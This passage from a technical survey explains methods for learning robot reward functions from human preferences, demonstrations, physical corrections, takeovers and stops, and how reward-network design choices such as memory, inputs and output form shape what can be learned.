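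In the first section's coffee kitchen, with a discount of 0.9, the best return is 8. Suppose the carrier can also wait for a step, with a reward of 0. Waiting reduces the best return to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the regret of waiting is 0.8.

| Step | Reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the kitchen | 0 | −0.8 |
| Step onto the rug | −3 | −2 |
| Step onto the tiles | −1 | 0 |
| Step into the gap | −4 | −3 |
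| Step from any patch to the desk | 10 | 0 |

Someone who compares clips by partial return prefers waiting to stepping onto the tiles 73% of the time, because the return is 0 for waiting and −1 for stepping, while someone who compares them by regret prefers stepping 69% of the time.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better than the partial return model did, and led to policies that better served people's aims. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. Comparisons based on partial return may not do so in some settings, such as when each clip is a single step. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for tasks they don't know well. It also assumes that people ignore luck, so they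 would judge buying a lottery ticket a bad decision even if the ticket won.

Instructions can probably lead people to judge clips by either partial return or regret. Christiano and colleagues told their workers, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which favours partial return. Yet in the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, not just passing it, which fits the regret model better. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have no random outcomes. An engineer who shows people two complete deliveries from the same kitchen can therefore mostly avoid having to choose between the models.

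What the network learns depends on how people judge the clips. In both models, the loss is computed in the same way from the sum of the network's outputs over each clip. If people judge by regret, the best-fitting outputs are therefore the optimal advantages in the right-hand column, and the network learns no reward for reaching the desk. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if an engineer then uses these outputs as a reward.

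If the robot uses exact advantages as its reward, the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the best possible return is 0, and the robot achieves it by taking the best action each time. Learning may even be easier, because each step's score already shows whether the action was right. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the partial-return method works well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

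A trained network only approximates the advantages, and its errors can matter when the robot can return to an earlier state. If the errors make the estimated advantages around a loop add up to more than zero, a robot that maximises their undiscounted sum does better by circling forever than by finishing the delivery. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state, which needs no further reinforcement learning.

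Advantages also transfer less well to new conditions than rewards do, because they depend on the dynamics, and transfer is the main benefit of inferring a reward. Suppose builders lengthen the corridor beyond the tiles by four steps that carry no reward. The true return of that route falls to −1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 4.9, so the rug, at 6, is now better. If the network scores the new steps as zero, a robot that uses the old advantages still prefers the tiles, which total 0 against −2 for the rug.

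### Several labels for one pair

A comparison can combine several judgements into one answer. For example, a robot serving toast might use its gripper's fingers in one run, which is unhygienic, and use a spatula but drop the toast in another. People may agree on both faults but disagree about which run is better overall.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities they are judging, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness, and pick the better run on each. A single network, built on a pretrained model that processes images and text, takes in the camera images and the name of a quality and outputs a score. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss separately to each named quality:

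L(θ) = −Σ log P(the run preferred on quality k, given the scores for quality k)

The program next scores every recorded run on every quality, and trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions when given those scores as text. It does this instead of ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs too many runs for a physical robot. When using the trained policy, the engineer asks for high scores. The robot can then combine qualities it has seen only separately. In one simulation, the data contained fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg, and the policy learned to place objects quickly on the right peg.

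Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with 20 runs per task. *Filtered cloning* uses success labels to pick out the robot's own successful runs, and copies these together with the original demonstrations.

| Success rate | Setting a table | Serving toast | Folding shorts | Cube in a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
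| One overall preference per pair | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Named qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The version with one overall preference had about as many labels as the version with named qualities, except for the shorts, where matching the number would have required too much labelling. Both versions trained the policy in the same way, so the difference in results probably comes from the labels. The cube task favours the new method, because a single overall preference cannot indicate which of three bowls the user wants this time. The gap is still large without that task, with averages of 73% for named qualities, 39% for one overall preference and 40% for filtered cloning.

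Each label took a little over half as much time, because people could give several answers after watching one pair of videos. In the toast task, people gave 1,477 labels for 295 pairs, using 41 different names for the qualities they judged. Torne and colleagues fixed the qualities in advance in the other three tasks, so most of the evidence supports asking about several qualities rather than letting people invent their own.

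The success rate also depends on how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. When the researchers averaged the same scores into one number and used it to weight the recorded actions, the success rate fell to 18%. When they used one overall preference and trained the policy in the original way, it was 79%.

A more basic limitation of success labels is that a label for the whole run does not show which step went wrong. Perfect runs are also rare when a robot has to complete several steps in sequence, as in setting a table. Policies trained on success labels for this task learned where to put the plates but often dropped them. Brown and colleagues describe an older approach by Shiarlis and colleagues for finding a policy that matches the average feature counts of successful demonstrations but not those of failed ones.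 However, the engineer has to supply the features, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them.

### Predicting rewards directly from behaviour

All the comparison methods still assume a formula for how people choose. If the engineer has many examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known, a network can learn how behaviour relates to reward without such a formula. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to take in behaviour and output the reward behind it. The behaviour can be anything that depends on the goal, even a gesture.

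The training data covers many tasks. For each one, it contains some trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. The network has two parts:

1. An *encoder* f takes in a set of trajectories and summarises them as a list of numbers that represents the task.
2. A *reward head* g takes in this summary and any state, and outputs the reward of that state.

Training minimises the average squared error over all tasks and labelled states:

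L = average of [g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s)]²

where R is the true reward. The labelled states don't have to appear in the trajectories. It is often better if they come from elsewhere, because the network has to be accurate wherever the robot will later go, not just where the demonstrator went. For a new task, the engineer supplies only trajectories. The encoder runs once, and the reward head then scores every state the robot reaches while it learns a policy.

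Schwarzer and colleagues proved that the method becomes *Bayes-optimal* as the number of training tasks approaches infinity. The inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability. The policy that is best for this average also has the highest expected return, because returns are sums of rewards. Suppose a gesture in the kitchen is equally likely whether the tiles are worth −1 or −5, while the rug is worth −2 in both cases. The average for the tiles is −3, so the expected return is 6 on the tiles and 7 on the rug, and the robot takes the rug.

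The proof needs several assumptions:

- The states and actions lie within a bounded range, returns are bounded, and the reward changes continuously from state to state.
- The network can represent the right answer, responds smoothly to its inputs, and training finds the lowest possible error.
- The labelled states cover every state the robot could reach.
- The behaviour and rewards in use come from the same distribution as those in the training data.

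Training cannot guarantee that a large neural network reaches the lowest possible error, but the last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. In one test, a simulated arm always reached for a point on the opposite side of the table from its goal. The network inferred the goal almost perfectly because it had learned to reverse the reflection. If a new user reached straight for the goal, the same network would place the reward on the wrong side. Even a Bayes-optimal prediction can be inaccurate. If the behaviour contains no information about the goal, the best available prediction is the average over all the training tasks.

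### How much labelled data it takes

The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *reach*, the arm moves its gripper to a goal, and in *pick-place*, it picks up an object and carries it to a goal. By default, the training data contained 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. A score of 1 would mean being at the goal the whole time, 0 means no progress on average, and a negative score means moving away from the goal.

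In one pick-place test, the demonstrations were only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without touching the object. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored 0 or less. These three methods had no labelled rewards, and copying a gesture does not move an object, so the comparison mainly shows that pure imitation cannot solve the task.

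Schwarzer and colleagues used a harder set of demonstrations to measure how much training data the method needs. In these, the arm drew circles around a mirror image of the goal, with 10 demonstrations per task.

| Training tasks | Reach: 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 | 10,000 | Pick-place: 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
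| 320 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

With the true reward, policies scored 0.96 on reach and 0.90 on pick-place. Task variety seems to matter more than the number of labels. On reach, 128,000 labels from 1,280 tasks gave 0.86, while 800,000 labels from 80 tasks gave 0.81. The pick-place scores are less certain, with standard errors of up to 0.09, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.71 in the middle row may be due to chance.

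Most failures came from gaps in the labels. Where the labelled states missed a region the robot could explore, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong states, and the policy learned to reach them. In pick-place, the network also tended to fit the large reward for success better than the small rewards for approaching and grasping the object, so policies often never picked it up. Schwarzer and colleagues raised the share of training examples that showed an object being carried in response to this problem. They also suggest labelling the states that the policy visits as it learns, much as Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons throughout training.

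Predicting something simpler than a reward can avoid this problem. When the network output only the goal's position and a ready-made controller moved the arm, 80 training tasks were enough for a pick-place score of 0.76. But the engineer must already know that the tasks differ only in the goal's position, and must have a controller that can reach it.

The method also did at least as well as an earlier one that learns people's biases with a planner network, on grid worlds designed for the earlier method. Scripts or planning algorithms produced all the behaviour in these tests, including the gestures. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn to interpret consistent behaviour, even when it is strange, but they don't show that people's gestures are consistent enough for this to work. To test that, researchers would have to record how people behave on hundreds of assigned tasks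 with known rewards, and people may behave differently when they pursue their own goals.

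## Learning from interaction logs: corrections, interventions and stops

People have to set aside time to give demonstrations and labels, whereas interaction logs build up during ordinary use. People rarely explain why they push the robot's arm, take over its controls or press stop, so the engineer has to decide what each event implies about the reward, and what to infer when people do none of these things.

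| Event in the log | Usual reading | Usual reading of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the arm | The altered path is better than the planned one | The planned path is good enough |
| Takeover | The robot's course had become worse than the person's own | The robot is doing about as well as the person would |
| Stop | Halting is better than continuing | Continuing is at least as good as halting |

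These readings all treat the person as choosing between options, so the Boltzmann choice formula applies. For a stop with β = 1, it gives

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(continue) − R(halt)))

Suppose stopping has a return of 0. The person stops the robot 0.7% of the time if continuing would have a return of 5, but 88% of the time if the cup is about to spill and continuing would have a return of −2. A stop is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

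A takeover provides more information, because the person goes on to demonstrate an alternative. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to take over as well as the actions that follow, so their method also learns from moments when nobody intervenes. Written in terms of expected returns, the model is

P(takeover) = F((V_person − V_robot − c) / σ)

where V_person is the return from the person's own course, V_robot is the return they expect from the robot, c is how much worse the robot must be before they bother to act, σ is the noise in their decision, and F is the cumulative normal curve. In the first section's kitchen, the tiles return 8 and the rug 6. With σ = 1 and c = 1, someone who sees the robot heading for the rug takes over 84% of the time. If they are busy and c is 3, they do so 16% of the time. Silence may only mean that the mistake was not worth getting up for. MILE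 uses this model to learn a policy, not a reward.

People who take over from a robot don't always choose a better action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A network that treats every correction as an improvement would learn from many comparisons that wrongly rank the person's action above the robot's.

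### From a push to a new reward

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) used the push to change the reward during the task. The reward is a weighted sum of features, where θ is the vector of weights and Φ(ξ) is the vector of feature totals along a path ξ.

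1. The robot plans the path ξ_R that scores best under its current weights.
2. The person pushes the arm, and the program works out the path they seem to want, ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U. Here U holds the force of the push at that moment and zero at all others. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly while its ends stay fixed, and μ sets the size of the bend.
3. The program changes the weights: θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].
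4. The robot plans a new path with these weights and carries on.

The update comes from a behaviour model in which people want a path with a high return but prefer not to push hard:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the partition function around the planned path, which leaves

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The effort term does not contain θ, so it does not affect the estimate. With a prior that keeps θ near its starting value, the most probable weights are the starting weights plus α times the sum of all feature differences so far. This is the observed-minus-expected rule again, with the robot's own plan in place of the expected behaviour.

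Suppose the coffee robot has an arm, and its features are the cup's height above the table and its tilt. The planned path has totals of 0.8 for height and 0.1 for tilt, and the pushed path has 0.5 and 0.2. With α = 1, the weight for height falls by 0.3, so the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the delivery, including in places where nobody pushed it.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm started with the wrong reward, and participants had to make it keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or avoid a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way and then returned to its plan. Correcting the learning robot took significantly less force and contact time, and its paths came closer to the intended ones. On a seven-point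 scale, participants rated its understanding at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They found it no more predictable, with ratings of 4.7 and 4.9.

The test was fairly easy. The researchers chose the goal and showed participants the desired path, and the reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. A push therefore only had to move one weight in the right direction.

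### A push that moves two things

In the example, the push also increased the cup's tilt from 0.1 to 0.2, so the update raises the weight for tilt by 0.1 and the robot learns to favour tilting a cup of hot coffee. A 2018 version of the method changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, here height. To compare the changes, the engineer first has to put the features on a common scale.

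In one simulation from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person trying to lower the cup also tended to pull it towards their body. The person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. When height and tilt both started out wrong, updating one weight at a time produced a more accurate reward. When only height was wrong, this version did better on tilt but worse on height. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but did not reduce the time or force people needed. Participants knew which version they were using, so they may have adapted their pushes to it.

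Neither version helps if people push for a reason that is missing from the list of features, such as the noise of the arm's motor. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot check how well its candidate rewards explain the push, and learn less from the push when none explains it well. This reduced unintended learning in a user study with a robot arm. The engineer could also add the missing feature, as the next section describes.

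### When a network replaces the weights

With a reward network, the feature totals give way to the network's return R, and the same update becomes

θ ← θ + α[∂R(ξ_H)/∂θ − ∂R(ξ_R)/∂θ]

This is the previous section's update for comparisons, with the pushed path as the preferred one but without the factor (1 − P). The steps therefore do not shrink as the network's ranking of the two paths comes to match the person's, so using the comparison loss itself is safer.

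When the reward function is a neural network, the engineer can no longer limit an update to a single feature. The network's weights are shared, so one push on the robot can change the reward everywhere. Training therefore needs many corrections, probably from many people.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, trained networks on 876 real corrections. The data came from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, who had 60 people supervise an arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each correction divides the record into the robot's motion before the person stepped in, the rest of its planned motion, and the motion the person made instead. The program turns these into comparisons in several ways:

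- The corrected motion is better than the planned one, either on average or at each of 30 matching points.
- Before the correction, each moment is better than the next, because the person steps in after watching the motion get worse.
- The motion first improves and then gets worse. The program estimates where the peak was.

The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and scores each moment of the motion. Its inputs are still hand-chosen features, such as progress towards a possible goal and how clearly the motion shows where the robot is going. Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the scores could identify the goal of a new correction and predict how soon the person would step in. The goal error in the table measures how far the predicted distribution over goals is from the target, so zero is perfect.

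| Source of the comparisons | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, network | Timing error, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, on average | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected and planned motion, point by point | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak, then decline | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The point-by-point comparisons identified the goal best, and the steady decline best predicted when people would step in. A combination of the two did well on both tests but was not significantly better than the best single source on either. The results held up for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

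However, training used both the corrections and the true goal of each trial, which an ordinary log does not contain. Wang and Fitzgerald describe the scores as a value function that approximates the person's hidden reward, but they did not train a policy on it, so their results don't show whether a robot using these scores would need fewer corrections.

How much the timing of a correction helps also depends on when the robot has to infer the goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that timing helped the robot identify the goal at the start of a correction, but added little once the person had let go of the arm.

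### Late reactions

Suppose the robot tilts the cup as it leaves the kitchen, but the person notices and takes over only when coffee starts to drip near the desk. A program that attributes the mistake to the last few seconds before the takeover will penalise the area around the desk and treat the tilt that caused the drip as acceptable.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, address late takeovers by asking people how late they were. People rate each takeover from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, when the vehicle has crashed or they can no longer prevent a crash. The method assumes that a person takes over once the total cost of recent actions exceeds a threshold α, which is higher for later reactions. For example, a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover at α = 3 had a total cost above 3, while a stretch with no takeover at α = 2 had a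 total cost of at most 2. The program can therefore label the first stretch as worse without knowing which action caused the high cost.

The cost network learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It also learns from the person's own actions with added noise ε, where the cost should equal the size of the noise:

L = [c(s, a + ε) − ‖ε‖]²

Zhu and colleagues then train a policy to copy the person's actions and to keep the learned cost low everywhere else. Because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, the method learns a reward function as well as a policy.

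Real people supervised the training in three simulated driving tasks, though Zhu and colleagues do not report how many. The table shows the results on a four-lane highway. A failure means the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Distance | Runs ending in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the takeovers | 510 | 85% |
| Blaming a fixed period before each takeover | 130 | 100% |
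| Comparing pairs of clips | 513 | 83% |
| Using reported delays | 928 | 34% |

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, the new method completed 72% of runs, compared with 61% for both copying and fixed-period blame. At an intersection, it completed about as many runs as copying, but failed in 40% of all runs, compared with 45% for copying.

The method needs both parts of its training. On the highway, the failure rate was 99% without the noise-based loss and 84% with that loss alone. Accurate reports of delay also matter. The failure rate rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers used the level of delay they had asked for instead of the one people reported.

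A separate test with a simulated expert measured how much delay alone hurts performance. Policies for a humanoid, trained to imitate equal amounts of takeover data, scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

### When silence counts as approval

How much a robot can infer from an uninterrupted delivery depends on how often the person is watching. Suppose someone who is watching stops 90% of bad deliveries and 5% of good ones. If they always watch, an uninterrupted delivery is 9.5 times as probable when the delivery is good as when it is bad. If they watch only half the time, this ratio falls to 1.8. A stop is 18 times as probable for a bad delivery as for a good one in both cases, because people press stop only when they are watching.

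Inattention therefore weakens the evidence from silence but not from stops, so it is useful for the log to record whether anyone was present. The engineer must also avoid counting one silence many times. A program that treats every tenth of a second without a stop as a separate approval would count 600 approvals in a minute when the person was out of the room.

Even attentive people miss some failures. In Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting experiment, each participant watched 64 trials with either a poor robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials without help, or a good one, which would have succeeded in 75%.

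| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

At these rates, people were about 9 times as likely to stay silent before a success as before a failure with the poor robot, and about 32 times as likely with the good one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot and miss more of its mistakes. They suggest that people instead held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

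By contrast, Zhu and colleagues assume that people become less attentive as a robot improves. Both may be right in different settings. The shape-sorting participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra pay, so they had good reason to keep watching. People who have used a reliable robot for months may not have such a reason.

### A log shaped by the robot that was running

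A log contains reactions only to what the robot did. Suppose people would most like the coffee robot to cross the tiles, but it always heads for the narrow gap, and they push it onto the rug because the rug is closer. If the program treats the corrected routes as demonstrations, it will infer that people prefer the rug to everything else. If it treats each correction as a comparison with the robot's planned route, it will correctly infer that people prefer the rug to the gap, but it will learn nothing about the tiles. The log therefore has to include the planned route as well as the correction.

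Once the robot has learned to take the rug, people may start pushing it towards the tiles, and those pushes supply the missing comparison. This is a reason to keep collecting data after each update, as Christiano and colleagues did with comparisons of clips. The old log may also become a poor guide to what new reactions mean, because people react differently depending on how well the robot performs. Wang and Fitzgerald tested their networks on new people, but the robot's motions came from the same scripted experiment, so it is unclear how well the scores would apply to a robot that moves differently.

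Good supervision also keeps some of the most informative events out of the logs, because people usually step in before a crash. Zhu and colleagues added unsupervised simulated runs, in which the program recorded failures automatically. This reduced the failure rate on the highway from 50% to 34%. An engineer cannot collect such data with a real car, and would need a simulator or a task in which failures do little damage.

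### Corrections compared with other feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared corrections with five other kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They generated all the feedback by computer, using the true reward and trained expert policies. For each kind, they trained reward networks on 10,000 examples and then trained new policies on those rewards in ten simulated environments.

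No kind of feedback was best in every task. Scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally gave the best policies, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Most research relies on comparisons of clips, but other kinds of feedback often matched or beat them. In some tasks, including the four-legged ant, every kind did much worse than the true reward.

When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than rewards learned from scores for groups of situations. Averaging the reward networks from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task.

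These experiments give little evidence of how useful a real log would be. The simulated corrections came from an expert policy, and the researchers kept only those that improved the robot's behaviour, whereas the people in *Q-OIL* often made it worse. Metz and colleagues also gave each kind of feedback the same number of examples rather than the same amount of human time, and few people could score 10,000 groups of situations. Their six kinds of feedback do not include stops, silence or the timing of a correction.

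## Network designs and what each assumes about the task

Whatever kind of data people provide, an engineer must choose the reward network's inputs, whether it has memory, and the form of its output. Each choice limits the reward functions that training can find, so it rests on an assumption about the task. If that assumption is false, more demonstrations or corrections will not help.

### What the network receives

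| Input | What the reward can express | A task that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State only | Where the robot and the objects should be | Lifting a cup with as little motor effort as possible |
| State and action | Also how the robot should move | Penalising a fall that ends the run, but not a safe crossing |
| State, action and next state | Also what the action led to | Taking a different route from yesterday's |

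A reward that depends on the state and action can represent the risk of a fall only as an average penalty. If one in ten crossings of a wet floor ends in a fall, and a fall should score −20, the best single score for stepping onto the floor is −2. That score stays at −2 even after the floor dries. If the network also receives the next state, it can assign the −20 to the fall itself. Rewards that depend only on the state often transfer better, for reasons given in a later section.

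The choice of input coordinates also limits what the cost can depend on. In the plate and almond tasks described earlier, Finn and colleagues left the joint angles out of the cost network's input, so the cost could not depend on the arm's posture. Such a cost would fail in a kitchen where the elbow might hit a shelf. Measuring the gripper's position relative to the target slot also made all the slots equivalent, which would be wrong if one slot were next to a wine glass.

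Camera images leave out much less, but they make the reward harder to determine. Finn and colleagues tried to learn costs directly from pixels and failed because the demonstrations didn't constrain the costs enough. For the almond-pouring task, they instead compressed each image to two points, which can track a cup but probably can't show how full it is.

### Scoring each moment alone

Most of the reward networks described so far are *feed-forward* networks, which score each moment separately and add up the scores. Such a reward is *Markovian* (it depends only on the present) and *additive*.

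Suppose a robot should wipe the table and then set down a plate, and the network receives only the arm's position and what the arm is holding. If wiping scores 2 and setting down the plate scores 3, the total is 5 in either order, because the robot passes through the same states. A person may always prefer that the robot wipe first, but the Bradley-Terry model will predict a 50% chance of that preference whatever the scores are. The engineer could fix this by adding "table wiped" to the state, as with other preferences that depend on history.

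Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, had the network learn what to remember. Their reward depends on a hidden state h, which the network updates at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

return = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

Training fits both the reward R and the update rule δ. The update rule is an *LSTM*, a recurrent network with learned gates that control which information it keeps from one step to the next.

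In one test, a simulated agent had to collect a key before a treasure zone gave any reward, but the state contained only the agent's position. The networks learned from the true total return of each trajectory. The memoryless network predicted this total for new trajectories with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best LSTM design overall. However, an accurate total does not guarantee accurate rewards for each step. Another LSTM design, which predicted only the total and calculated each step's reward by subtraction, had a slightly lower error on the total, at 0.36, but its error on individual steps was 0.010, about the same as the memoryless network's 0.011 and ten times that of the best design.

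The policy needs a memory as well. A robot must know whether it has wiped the table to choose when to set down the plate. Early and colleagues therefore gave the policy the network's hidden state as an extra input. Without any such input, agents did poorly even when trained on the true reward. These experiments used computed labels rather than human ones, and the researchers limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew two were enough.

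### Transformers and the case for memory

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used a *transformer*, a network that learns how much each moment should draw on information from other moments. It scores a clip as

score = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

where the reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to time t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. They let the model express that one fall matters more to a person than many ordinary steps. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores.

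When the robot learns a policy, however, it uses only the predicted reward r̂ₜ and drops the weights. A moment with a weight near zero has little effect on the loss, so the comparisons hardly constrain its reward, but that reward still counts in full during policy learning.

Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves. In their tests, the transformer did better on average than an LSTM and a memoryless network in all three groups of tasks. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) repeated some of the tests with the same human labels and a more carefully tuned memoryless network, which was also trained on shorter excerpts of the clips. The table shows average scores. The arm's score is its success rate in per cent, and for the other tasks, 100 is expert performance.

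| Reward used to train the policy | Mazes | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Memoryless network | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| Memoryless network, retuned | not tested | 87.8 | 79.7 |

Most of the apparent benefit of memory in hopping and walking came from a weak baseline. The advantage in the mazes may be real, because an agent's direction matters there, but nobody retuned the memoryless network for those tasks. The clearest evidence that memory helps comes from a task that requires counting. With 300 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip in each jump from the transformer reward but not from a memoryless one.

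Later results also depend on the task. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from 100 crowd workers for mazes and locomotion. In the mazes, a transformer reward averaged 49 and a memoryless one 26. For closing a window with a robot arm, the transformer scored 74% and the memoryless reward 75%, since the task is the same short sequence every time. Tuning may again explain part of the difference on other tasks. On one hopping task, the memoryless reward in *PrefMoE* scored 27.5, while the retuned one in *Inverse Preference Learning* had scored 70.2 with different labels.

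Yuan and colleagues mainly wanted to relax another assumption, that everyone who labels the clips has the same reward in mind. Their network contains four reward "experts" and a gate that weights each expert for each clip. This raised the average locomotion score from 77 to about 84, but the benefit was negligible with only 10 labellers. The gate receives the robot's motion but not the labeller's identity, so if two people disagree about the same pair of clips, the network still has to give a single probability for both.

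### Memory as a list of stages

A *reward machine* is a more explicit form of memory. It has a few stages, the events that move the task from one stage to the next, and a reward rule for each stage. The plate task needs three stages: table not wiped, table wiped, and plate set down. An engineer can read and check these stages much more easily than the numbers in an LSTM.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, inferred reward machines from expert behaviour without access to the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also works without the rewards and the stages, but assumes the observed policies are optimal. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, removed the need to label events and let the program choose which trajectories to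 extend. They tested this on grid worlds.

A reward machine suits tasks with a few distinct stages. In one task that Early and colleagues designed, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. A reward machine does not suit this task because it would need a separate stage for every level of charge.

### The shape of the output

Finn and colleagues computed the cost as

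c(x, u) = ‖A·y + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where y is a list of features that the network computes from its input x, u is the list of motor torques, and w is a fixed weight. Training adjusts A, b and the network. In their simulated tasks, the network had two hidden layers of 24 to 52 units, followed by 20 or 100 features.

The squared term is zero where A·y equals −b and grows with distance from that target. For tasks with a known goal, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reward, the negative distance between the state and the goal in a learned space. Such a reward suits placing a plate in a slot but not patrolling a building, which has no final position to approach.

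The form is also why the version without hidden layers failed at pouring. It can only reward a tilt that changes in proportion to the cup's position, so the robot would start tilting the cup on the way. Pouring requires keeping the cup upright until the robot reaches the target and tilted from then on.

Because the cost is never negative, a robot that could end a run early would never incur more cost by stopping than by continuing, even if it ended the run by dropping the plate. Finn and colleagues avoided this by giving every run the same length. The fixed weight w also penalises effort equally everywhere, so the cost cannot represent a preference for a firm push on a jar lid but a light touch on a glass.

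Limiting the output's range also assumes a limit on how much any one moment can matter. Some of the memoryless networks that Yuan and colleagues tested end in a function that keeps every score between −1 and 1. The scores of two moments can then differ by at most 2, so 21 steps that are each 0.1 better will outweigh one step in which the robot breaks a plate.

### Two penalties on the cost

A flexible network can fit a few dozen demonstrations with a very irregular cost. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to discourage this. Writing cₜ for the cost of the state at time t, the penalty on abrupt changes is

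g_smooth = Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

It is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate, and it applies to demonstrations and to the robot's own samples. The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall throughout:

g_fall = Σ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]²

As printed, this formula penalises a step only if the cost rises by more than 1. Changing the −1 to +1 would penalise any step in which the cost does not fall by at least 1, which is closer to the stated aim.

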